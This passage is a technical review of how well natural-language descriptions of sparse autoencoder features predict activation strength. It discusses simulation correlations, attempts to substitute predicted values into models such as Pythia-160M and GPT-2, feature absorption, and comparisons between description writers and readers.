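These correlations may seem surprisingly low to anyone who has browsed a feature's strongest examples, which usually fit the description well. Templeton and colleagues measured this fit for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They gave Claude 3 Opus about 1,000 activations of each feature and asked it to rate how well the description matched the text. A rating of 0 meant the feature was irrelevant to the whole passage, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the text on which it fired. Ratings in between meant the connection was looser,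 or the relevant text was not close to the activation.

The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions closely, but the fit worsened as activations weakened. Weak activations were often still somewhat related to the concept. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they were easy to describe, so the results may not hold for typical features.

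van der Ben and colleagues also tested the stability of a related measure, called purity. A language model labels ordinary text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits a description, and the score is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on the best-fitting text. Like simulation scores, purity scores showed no lasting differences between features when new passages were drawn from the same corpus, with estimates of −0.01 and −0.08. The link between strength and relevance may hold on average, but a purity score from a single sample is a poor guide to any particular feature.

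A clear link of this kind is compatible with EleutherAI's weak correlations, partly because the ratings measure how relevant passages are at a given strength, whereas a predictor has to infer strength from relevance. Suppose that a feature has 100 strong activations and 900 weak ones, and that the rater gives the top rating of 3 to all of the strong ones and 300 of the weak ones. Only 100 of the 400 passages rated 3 then have a strong activation, so someone who knows only that a passage fits the description perfectly should still guess that its activation is weak. The rating scale also stops at 3, so it can't distinguish between two passages that both fit the description but have activations of 5 and 9.

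Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose predicted and true strength have a correlation of 0.2 and both follow a bell curve. Cases whose prediction is one standard deviation above average will then have true strengths 0.4 standard deviations higher, on average, than cases whose prediction is one below. With 1,000 cases in each group, that difference is about nine times the standard error, and a chart of the averages would show an obvious upward trend. But if you draw one case from each group, the one with the higher prediction is stronger only 61% of the time. For two active cases drawn at random from the whole set, the predictions order them correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

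In EleutherAI's results, features fired more strongly on average when the predictions were higher, but the actual strength varied so much for any one prediction that EleutherAI saw no way to predict it reliably.

### Higher correlations in tests with inactive cases

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report correlations much higher than 0.2. Their tests include cases where the feature doesn't fire, so a predictor gets credit for correctly predicting zero.

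Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested Neuronpedia's descriptions of 1,550 features from Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation over the tokens of each passage averaged 0.43. Descriptions from models they trained for the task reached at most 0.46. Telling one passage from another doesn't raise the score, so their method is stricter in that respect than pooling all tokens. They also define activation as the dot product of the model's vector and the feature's direction, without setting negative or small values to zero, so their simulator also has to predict variation that an SAE would discard. For comparison, Chen found a pooled correlation of 0.33 on passages cut at random positions.

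Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) report higher figures in *SAGE*, where they tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. Descriptions that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass, following Neuronpedia's approach, had average correlations of 0.52 to 0.70, depending on the model and layer. Descriptions that it revised after experiments on the feature had average correlations of 0.65 to 0.83. The test passages came from groups with high, medium and low activation, so many tokens were inactive, but apparently no passage was inactive throughout.

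Han and colleagues also tested whether new text written to fit a description would activate the feature. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, the single-pass descriptions scored only 0.09 on this test, although their average correlation on existing passages was 0.65. A description can evidently help pick out the likely tokens in a passage that activates the feature without being precise enough to identify what activates it.

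The highest typical correlation comes from a model of protein sequences rather than text. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on this model, ESM-2, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features. Claude then used the descriptions and the proteins' database entries to predict each feature's highest value on new proteins. The median correlation with the actual values was 0.72.

The choice of proteins explains much of this number. For each feature, Simon and Zou aimed for ten proteins with no activation, ten from the top tenth of the feature's range, and two from each of the other tenths. If every protein lies in the middle of its tenth, a predictor that only separates zero from non-zero has a correlation of 0.71. The median alone is therefore no evidence that Claude did more than that, though it may well have, since the published examples show separate clusters of correctly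 predicted high and low values.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers took features associated with the success or failure of a task and had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing as each feature became more active. One description was of a gripper that hovered close to a coffee pot's handle without moving the pot. Another model then used the descriptions to judge 261 new video clips, which were not limited to clips where the feature was active. Across 12 feature-task pairs, its judgments had an average Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks) of 0.46 with the feature's activation, and an average AUC of 0.76.

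Descriptions of other features gave an AUC of 0.58 on the same clips. The right descriptions did better by 0.17 on average, but the confidence interval for this difference just includes zero after allowing for the small number of pairs. One description scored 0.42, worse than chance, while a description of a different feature scored 0.95 on the same clips. Rogers and colleagues accept the method in aggregate but treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

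Rajamanoharan and colleagues included a similar baseline in 2024, when they ran simulation on 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. The baseline, an SAE with random weights, still had an average correlation clearly above zero. Their simulator also predicted activations on the same passages used to write the descriptions, so the scores don't show how well the descriptions work on new text.

| Study | Cases in the correlation | Inactive cases? | Result |
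|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Last tokens on which the feature fires | No | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| Chen | All tokens, passages cut at random positions | Yes | 0.33 |
| Li and colleagues | All tokens, passage by passage | Yes | 0.43 |
| Rogers and colleagues | Video clips | Yes | 0.46 (Spearman) |
| Han and colleagues | All tokens in passages with high, medium or low activation | Inactive tokens only | 0.52 to 0.70 (single-pass descriptions) |
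| Simon and Zou | Highest value per protein | Yes, about a quarter | 0.72 (median) |

EleutherAI's figure can't be ranked against the others, because a correlation over all cases barely depends on how well a predictor estimates strength. For the invented values of the bridge feature, a predictor that perfectly predicts only whether the feature is on or off already has an overall correlation of 0.837, the square root of μ²/(μ² + σ²). If its estimates for the active cases also correlate with the true values at ρ and are scaled optimally, the share of variance explained rises to (μ² + ρ²σ²)/(μ² + σ²). A ρ of 0.2, about what EleutherAI measured, raises the overall correlation only to 0.844.

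A predictor with an overall correlation of 0.7 may therefore have almost no ability to estimate strength, or it may estimate strength fairly well but often misidentify which tokens are active. None of the newer studies reports a separate correlation for active cases, so they don't show whether today's much stronger models would do better than Llama 3.1 8B on EleutherAI's last task.

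## What happens when predicted values replace the real ones inside the model?

A stricter test is to run the model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. Researchers bypass the encoder, pass the predictions to the decoder, and let the later layers continue from the resulting vector. They then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token, usually with cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 24.

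This test penalises errors that don't affect a correlation. If a feature's true value is a, its predicted value is â and its decoder direction is d, the substitution adds an error of (â − a)d to the vector. Predictions ten times the true values correlate perfectly with them, but add an error nine times as large as the feature's real contribution.

False alarms also add up across features. Suppose 32 of 32,768 features are active, each with a value of 1, and all decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The active features then add up to a vector of length √32, or about 5.7. At a specificity of 99%, about 320 inactive features would get a positive value. If each of those values is 1, they add an error of length √320, or about 17.9, which is about three times the length of the correct vector.

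### One neuron at a time

Bills and colleagues tried a small version of this test in 2023, replacing the values of one neuron at a time with predicted ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes their ablation score, which compares how much the model's output changes with the predicted values and how much it changes when the neuron is given its average value on every input. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. On random text, most of their descriptions scored very close to 0.

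*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applied a similar test to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using descriptions that are weighted sums of concepts. Predictions from the best set of descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true values but an ablation score of only 0.07.

A rough calculation shows why the second number is so much lower. With a correlation of r and the best possible rescaling, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always predicting the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − r²). For r = 0.38 this gives 0.07, in line with the measured score. A correlation of 0.7, near the top of the published range for SAE features, would give only 0.29.

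One neuron may also have little influence on the output. Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL have the causal effects their descriptions imply, and found little or no such effect even for the highest-scoring descriptions. Replacing a whole layer at once avoids this problem, because a layer's combined output affects the model's output more than a single neuron does.

### A feedforward layer in sentences

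In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI replaced the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They first trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the layer, using TopK to keep 32 features active on each token. A language model then described each feature in one sentence.

Llama 3 8B replaced the encoder. For each feature, it used the description and a piece of text to rate how strongly the last token represented the feature. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 10, but the prompt specifies a whole number from 0 to 9. According to the prompt, most tokens should have no relation to the feature, and only an exact match deserves a 9. As in simulation scoring, the researchers used the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings.

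They converted these averages into activation values by quantile normalisation, kept the 32 largest with TopK, and passed them to the transcoder's decoder. They then put the decoder's output back into Pythia and measured its next-token loss. They did this for 10,000 pieces of text, which took about 327 million ratings. They also ran versions that used predicted values for only some of the features and true values for the rest.

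### Quantile normalisation

The conversion step was necessary because Llama's raw ratings predicted high activations orders of magnitude too often. Quantile normalisation replaces each rating with the true value at the same percentile. For example, a rating higher than 99.9% of the ratings for a feature becomes the value higher than 99.9% of that feature's true values. The researchers calculated this conversion separately for each feature, using ratings for the 10,000 texts and true values from 10 million tokens.

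Suppose a feature has a value of 0 on 80% of the tokens in a large corpus, 3 on 10% and 8 on the remaining 10%. Llama rates it on ten texts. The highest rating becomes 8, the second highest becomes 3, and the other eight become 0.

| Text (invented values) | Average rating | After normalisation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5.0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4.2 | 0 | 8 |
| Seven others | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

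Before normalisation, all ten predictions are positive, so there are eight false alarms and no misses. Afterwards, there is one false alarm (B) and one miss (C). Because normalisation preserves the order of the ratings, it can't correct Llama's mistake of rating B above C. It also makes the number of positive predictions equal the number of active cases, so every remaining false alarm comes with a miss.

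### The loss after substitution

The researchers put the losses in context by comparing them with those of versions of Pythia-160M saved partway through training. The comparison is approximate because the loss on these texts did not fall steadily during training.

| What replaces the feedforward layer | Share of training after which Pythia had a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with true feature values | 25% |
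| Transcoder with normalised predictions for all features | 10–15% |
| Zeros (zero ablation) | About the same as with normalised predictions |
| Transcoder with unnormalised predictions | Almost none |

The transcoder itself raised the loss, even with the true values. Replacing those values with ones predicted from descriptions raised the loss further, to about the level of zero ablation. Llama's ratings were therefore hardly more useful than predicting that every feature is inactive. An SAE trained on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results.

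Replacing only part of the transcoder didn't help much. Replacing the features whose descriptions had the highest detection scores gave only slightly lower loss than setting them to zero. Replacing randomly chosen features was worse than zeroing them. Without normalisation, replacing even 20% of the features seriously harmed the model's performance.

They attribute the failure mainly to false alarms. The descriptions had a specificity of about 80%, which meant roughly 6,500 false alarms per token, while TopK keeps only 32 features. Normalisation removed most of the false alarms, but it also set many truly active features to zero.

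Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens with the same value each time, and the normalised predictions also pick 100 tokens. The predictions have a smaller squared error than zeros only if more than half of them are correct. If 40 are correct, for example, there are 60 misses and 60 false alarms, so 120 values are wrong, while predicting zero everywhere gets only 100 wrong. The model's loss need not follow squared error exactly, but this threshold could explain why randomly chosen features did worse than zeros and features with better descriptions did slightly better.

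The researchers conclude that the descriptions lack detail and suggest improving them by contrasting very similar features. The predictor, Llama 3 8B, may also be part of the problem, although a much larger predictor barely helped in EleutherAI's tests on Gemma 2 9B.

### A more favourable calibration

Normalisation worked better when the researchers took the true values from the 10,000 test texts instead of the 10 million tokens. With this change, the predictions did better than zero ablation.

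The difference comes from the small number of ratings. An average feature fires on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, so it should fire on about ten of the 10,000 texts, and many features should fire on none. The normalised values match the true ones less closely when the sample is smaller. With 1,000 texts, the mismatch was larger and the loss was much worse. The researchers expect that with 100,000 texts the predictions would do better than zero ablation without the special calibration, but say they can't be sure because the experiment would cost too much.

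The favourable result also depends on knowing how often each feature fires on the test texts. This information comes from the true values, which a real replacement for the encoder wouldn't have. If a feature never fires on those texts, for example, normalisation sets all its predictions to zero, however high Llama's ratings are. The result shows that the ratings contain some useful information about which texts activate a feature, but not that they could replace the encoder on new text.

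### Which missing features do the most damage

EleutherAI also tried replacing the whole encoder of its SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and found that this almost completely destroyed the model's performance. To see how accurate a working replacement would need to be, it kept some of the truly active features at their correct values and set the rest to zero, so the test had no false alarms.

The paper measured the damage by the KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the possible next tokens, weighted by p, where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. Keeping only the strongest 20% of the active features, about ten per token, gave a divergence of the same order of magnitude as the full SAE. Keeping randomly chosen features gave a similar result only when they made up most of the active ones.

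EleutherAI then kept only the active features that Llama identified from their descriptions, again with their correct values. Even when Llama found more than half of them, missing a few of the strongest could push the divergence above 10 nats. At that level, the original model's likely next tokens typically have less than 1/20,000 of their former probability. Sensitivity counts every active feature equally, so it doesn't reflect how much damage each missed feature does.

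### Token patterns instead of sentences

OpenAI had tried a similar substitution in 2024 with N2G explanations, which a program can apply without a language model. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to describe a neuron by the token sequences that activate it.

The program takes a passage that strongly activates the neuron and finds the token with the highest activation. It starts with that token alone and adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. It then replaces each of these earlier tokens with a padding token to see which ones matter, and turns those that don't into wildcards. Finally, it uses a small language model to generate substitutes for the important tokens and keeps those that still produce at least half the activation.

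The program stores the resulting patterns in a tree that starts at the activating token and runs backwards through the text. Each branch ends with the activation the program measured for that pattern, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the tree would start with "stop" and have a branch for each of the other two words. If the stored values were 0.9 and 0.6, the tree would predict 0.9 for "don't stop", 0.6 for "won't stop" and 0 for "bus stop".

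Foote and colleagues tested the trees on a small six-layer model, counting a neuron as firing when its activation reached half its maximum. The average F1 was 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last, where neurons tend to depend on longer contexts and more abstract concepts. A table that stored only the highest activation seen for each token scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers.

Gao and colleagues adapted N2G to SAE features. They built each tree from up to 16 randomly chosen activations instead of the strongest ones, and also checked whether a feature depended on position in the text. The quality of the patterns varied widely, from a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature to a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05 for another.

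To use the trees inside GPT-2 small, they multiplied each predicted value s by a constant c, chosen to bring it as close as possible to the true value a. Writing E for the average over tokens, the mean squared error is

E[(a − cs)²] = E[a²] − 2cE[sa] + c²E[s²]

Its slope with respect to c is −2E[sa] + 2cE[s²], which is zero when

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

Suppose a tree predicts 5 on four tokens and 0 everywhere else, and the true values on those four tokens are 9, 1, 0 and 0. The products of predicted and true values, sa, add up to 50 and the squared predictions, s², add up to 100, so c is 0.5 and each prediction of 5 becomes 2.5. This is the average true value on the four tokens, including the two where the feature doesn't fire. If a pattern is nearly always wrong, its predictions shrink almost to zero and do little harm.

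If the predictions are multiplied by a constant c fitted by least squares, their squared error on the tokens used for fitting can't be larger than with zeros, because c = 0 is one of the options. Quantile normalisation has no such safeguard, since it gives the highest ratings the feature's full strength even if they are usually wrong. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* doesn't report a test that shrinks Llama's predictions with a least-squares constant, so its poor result may be partly due to the calibration.

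Gao and colleagues put the reconstructed vectors into layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that the N2G patterns explained more of the model than bigrams do. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. The loss was lower for SAEs with more features and for SAEs with fewer features active at once. The patterns therefore preserve some information about context, but bigrams are a weak baseline for a language model. Gao and colleagues say that N2G can capture only very simple patterns.

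"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" avoids zero ablation as a baseline because setting the whole residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. The paper's largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by that measure, but the patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing one feedforward layer does less damage because the rest of the residual stream remains. The two experiments therefore can't settle whether token patterns work better than sentences.

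### Where the numbers came from

The two experiments show that human-readable explanations preserve some of what a layer does, but far too little to replace its encoder. Both experiments replaced the choice of active features along with their values, so neither isolates the effect of predicting strength. In the sentence experiment, wrong choices seem to have caused most of the damage. To test strength separately, an experiment would keep the correct set of active features and replace only their values.

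In both cases, the scale of the predictions also came from measurements of the feature. N2G stores activation values in its trees, and quantile normalisation uses the feature's full distribution of values. Llama's ratings determined only which texts received the high values. Even the best results therefore don't show that a sentence describing a feature is enough to predict its activation values.

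No one seems to have tried since to replace an encoder feature by feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, wrote that their own attempt had produced "mostly negative results". They compared the idea to concept bottleneck models, which are trained from the start to pass their computations through human-readable concepts, whereas in their experiment the concepts had to fit an existing model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a system to write text from which it can reconstruct a whole activation vector.

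## Why does a sentence leave the strength open?

Predicting a feature's value from a description depends on the feature, the sentence describing it and the simulator that uses the sentence to predict the value. Any of the three could cause the poor results. If the simulator is the problem, a better language model should do better with the same descriptions, whereas a problem with the sentence calls for better descriptions. Neither change will help much if the value depends on details that no short text could cover.

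### A value that depends on the whole vector

An SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum over the entire activation vector, which holds whatever the model has extracted from the text so far. Suppose that each concept in the text adds its own direction v to the vector, multiplied by a strength s. The sum is then

w·x = s₁(w·v₁) + s₂(w·v₂) + s₃(w·v₃) + …

Every concept contributes to the feature unless its direction is at right angles to w. The table shows an example, with invented numbers, for a feature described as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". A mention of the bridge contributes 3, and b = −1.

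| What the passage contains | Sum w·x | Activation value |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge alone | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The bridge and a concept that adds 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| The bridge and a concept that subtracts 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| The bridge and both of these concepts | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No bridge, but two concepts that each add 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The description fits the first four passages equally well, yet their values range from 0.8 to 2.6. The constant b magnifies the relative differences. When the sum falls by 40%, from 3 to 1.8, the value falls by 60%, from 2.0 to 0.8. In the last row, two loosely related concepts push the feature just above zero, even though the passage doesn't mention the bridge. This may be why the real Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other monuments.

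Effects of this size are plausible in a model that stores more concepts than its vector has dimensions, because the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size used in GPT-2 small, typically overlap by 1/√768, or about 0.036, where 1 means identical. If 32 other concepts are present, each as strong as the bridge, together they typically raise or lower the bridge's contribution by √32 × 0.036, or about 20%. For a contribution of 3, that is about 0.6. This is a rough guide, since related concepts overlap more than random ones, and training can adjust the encoder's weights to cancel some of the interference.

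*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests for context effects by adding a single adjective to a noun. It holds the surrounding text fixed and compares the sets of features active on the noun with and without the adjective. If features matched concepts neatly, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". SAEs could pass this kind of test on toy data, but the paper describes the sets in real models as unstable. The test shows that a neighbouring word can affect which features are active, but it doesn't measure how much the word changes their strength.

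Under TopK, a feature's activation must also be among the k largest on the same token. If the cut-off is 2.3, only the second passage in the table keeps its activation. A description of one feature can't include all the other features, and the transcoder from *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* has 32,767 others.

### Narrower features that take over

Some exceptions to a description are systematic. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature absorption as a broad feature failing to fire on part of a narrower concept that it should cover. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead.

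Training encourages one feature to cover two directions because this saves an activation. Suppose the model's vector for algebra text includes a "mathematics" direction and an "algebra" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate features would each have a value of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the algebra feature's decoder instead points along the sum of the two directions, that feature can produce the same vector alone with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, this frees one of the k places.

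*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows how the weights cause this in toy data where one concept never appears without a broader one. The narrow feature's decoder learned to write both concepts, and the broad feature's encoder learned a negative weight on the narrow one. That weight works like the concept that subtracts 1.2 in the bridge example, except that training produced it because it prevents double counting.

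Absorption can also be partial, with the broad feature still firing alongside the narrow one, but very weakly. This happened in the toy data when the narrow concept appeared with the broad one 95% of the time and alone in the other 5%. It also happened in TopK SAEs. Someone who reads the description "mathematics" would reasonably predict a high value for a passage full of algebra, but the true value may be close to zero.

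A describing model has little chance of noticing such exceptions. The usual procedure shows it only passages on which the feature fires, so it never sees the algebra passages on which the mathematics feature did not fire. If absorption is partial, the feature fires only weakly on those passages, and a sample of the strongest examples leaves them out.

Hierarchies of concepts can also lead an SAE to merge the narrow concepts into one shared feature. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this is cheaper under a penalty of λ per active feature. Suppose that k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together. Separate features cost kλ and leave no error. One shared feature costs λ but leaves an error of α² for each concept, where α is the size of the part that the shared direction misses. Sharing is cheaper if λ + kα² < kλ, which means

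λ > α² k/(k − 1)

The penalty must exceed 2α² with two concepts, but only about 1.1α² with ten. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the gaps between the decoder directions of parent and child concepts followed the predicted order. On word families held out from the analysis, the partial correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. A description based on apples would be too narrow for a feature that stands for the whole family.

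Larger SAEs tend to split a concept into several features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes and found one San Francisco feature in the smallest, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a group of features whose descriptions named different aspects of coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words that should activate it strongly according to its description, and they divided all activations by the feature's maximum. Every feature fired on all the groups of words, and none fired significantly more strongly on its own group than on the others. The differences between the descriptions did not match differences in activation strength, although lists of words may hide differences that would appear in full passages.

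### A sentence written from selected passages

Even when the strength follows a visible pattern, the procedure for writing descriptions tends to discard it. Paulo and colleagues prompt the describing model only for a short summary of what the passages have in common. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the tokens of "over the moon" have strengths of 5, 6 and 9, and the sample answer is "common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". A longer version, in which the describing model reasons step by step, includes the observation that the values are highest for the more common idioms, but the final description omits it.

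Removing the strengths from the prompt lowered the median fuzzing score only from 0.76 to 0.75 and the median detection score only from 0.74 to 0.73. These yes-or-no tests would not reveal a loss of numerical information, but the result suggests that the describing model made little use of the numbers. Scores rose only slightly when the number of passages increased from 10 to 40, and were no higher with 60.

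The choice of passages matters too. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages, but their accuracy fell faster towards the lower deciles of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues discuss two features that illustrate the errors in each direction.

| Passages shown to the describing model | Resulting description | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
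| Strongest | Buffers that separate or protect things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Strongest | Food and events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the buffer feature, the strongest examples led to a description that was too narrow. For the food feature, the weaker examples hid a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones, and the describing model instead gave a grammatical pattern that fits almost any sentence. Sampling from every decile did slightly better on average, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for using only the strongest examples.

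The better buffer description still doesn't help a reader predict strength. The strongest passages were about buffers in the ordinary sense, so references to the television character presumably activate the feature more weakly. But the description lists the two side by side, so a reader would have no reason to predict a lower activation for "Buffy" than for "buffer zone". Widening the description to cover weak activations improved predictions of whether the feature fires, but left out which cases make it fire more strongly. SAEs whose features are only on or off would avoid the problem of weak activations.

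### Words without units

Descriptions also share the vagueness of ordinary language, and Huang and colleagues remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". For example, they had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. English usage varies with the context, and they chose to include both, so the description covers four years instead of two. If the neuron fires on all four, a reader who excludes the endpoints misses half of them.

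Vagueness can't account for all the errors, however. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, and the error rates were still high.

When it's unclear exactly what a description covers, it's hard to tell whether a feature fires at all. Strength is harder to predict because descriptions also lack a scale. Words such as "often" and "sometimes" are common, but they refer to how frequently something occurs in the examples, and a reader can't convert them into activation values. A simulator that has to choose a number from 0 to 9 has no example of a 9 and can't tell how far below it a typical case falls. A rule is also awkward to put into words if the feature responds to counts or to the absence of something.

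### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Some features may have no short description in terms of the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which they call an output feature because it makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those passages have no simple property in common, and its description had a detection score of only 0.6.

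To predict the value of such a feature from text, a reader would have to anticipate what the model is about to write and how strongly it favors that continuation. Paulo and colleagues point out that this means approximating the model's own computation up to that point. The description "promotes words about reputation" may be complete and accurate, but the reader would still have to do most of that approximation. Across features, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and scores for how well a description matched the feature's effects, so some features that seem hard to interpret from their inputs have fairly clear effects.

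Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that can be understood only by looking at both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. It fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

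One study compared descriptions based on activating passages with two kinds based on output. One kind lists the tokens whose output scores the decoder direction raises most, and the other lists the tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. For the output test, another model used the description to pick which of three sets of text was written under the feature's influence, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, passage-based descriptions passed the output test for 49% of features, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based kinds. Passage-based descriptions generally did better on the input test, and combinations of the methods did best on both.

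The input test in this comparison checks strength only loosely. A description passes if the average activation on the five matching sentences is higher than on the five neutral ones. It could pass with averages of 1 and 0.9, or with one strong activation and four zeros on the matching sentences.

Whether a feature is better described by its inputs or its outputs seems to depend partly on the layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's input vocabulary and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary, then counted the features whose ten best-matching tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features had coherent input tokens in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of features with coherent output tokens started near zero and reached more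 than half in the last layer. The exact shares depend on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, but the pattern held when they varied them. In Gemma 2, by contrast, coherent groups were most common at both ends of the network on either measure. Features in the middle layers often had neither coherent input tokens nor coherent output tokens.

### A reader that favours the extremes

The simulator makes mistakes of its own. The excess of high predictions in the Pythia-160M experiment is not surprising, because a description doesn't include how rare a feature is. On the easier task with only active features, EleutherAI found that Llama chose low and high numbers more often than middle ones. Replacing its most likely answer with the probability-weighted average hardly changed this distribution.

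Favouring the extremes can't by itself explain the weak correlations. If a simulator sorted every case correctly into the weaker or stronger half and predicted just one number for each half, its predictions would still have a correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the feature's quantiles. Llama's predictions had a correlation of about 0.1, so most of the error must be in their order, which adjusting the scale can't correct. The order could be wrong because Llama interpreted the sentence badly or because the sentence didn't specify the order.

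### Changing the writer and the reader

One way to separate these explanations is to change only the model that reads the sentence, then change only who writes it. Paulo and colleagues did both with simulation scoring on about 100 features.

| Writer of the description | Reader | Median simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 |
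| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 |
| A person | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 |

The accuracy of the predictions depends on both who writes the description and who reads it, and the largest gain came from descriptions written by a person. These were no better than Llama's in fuzzing or detection, so they may contain details that help predict a number but don't help with a yes-or-no answer. Even so, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variance. The comparison doesn't include Claude reading a person's descriptions, which might combine the two gains.

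Other evidence suggests a larger role for the simulator. In Chen's test, Jev scored much higher than an open model with 8 billion parameters that read the same descriptions, so a weak simulator can evidently miss much of what a description contains. But these scores, like those in the table, include inactive tokens, so a stronger simulator may only be better at predicting where the feature fires, not how strongly.

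Human readers could help check whether descriptions convey strength, but so far they have had easier tasks. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people received a description and two similar texts, one that activated the feature strongly and one that didn't activate it at all, and had to say which was which. Descriptions from the paper's own method helped them more than those from other methods. This task tests whether a person understands what the feature responds to, but not whether they could use the description to tell an activation of 5 from one of 9.

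### Testing a feature without any description

Another approach shows the reader real examples instead of a sentence. If the reader still can't predict how strongly the feature fires, bad wording is not the cause.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a feature fired and had it write ten more of the same kind. They then measured the share of new texts on which the feature fired. They call this share the feature's sensitivity, but it is closer to the precision of an ideal description, since it measures how often the feature fires when it should.

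SAEs with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, and those with about a million averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. This decline with size would be expected if narrower features take over more cases. A few features were unreliable even though their descriptions scored well. In one of the largest SAEs, 1,347 features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

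The new texts seem to have been good. In a blind comparison, human raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Where raters couldn't tell a failed text from the real examples, the feature depends on a distinction that people can't see in the passages, so a description written from those passages is unlikely to capture it.

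Similar text did activate most of the features in this test, though, which puts more of the blame for wrong yes-or-no predictions on the description. A preliminary experiment supports this. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the examples in the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. The researchers suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

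The averages probably make the features look better than they are. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often failed to fire after the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, including many of those most likely to depend on distant context. They also counted any activation above zero as a success, so their results don't measure how strongly a feature fires.

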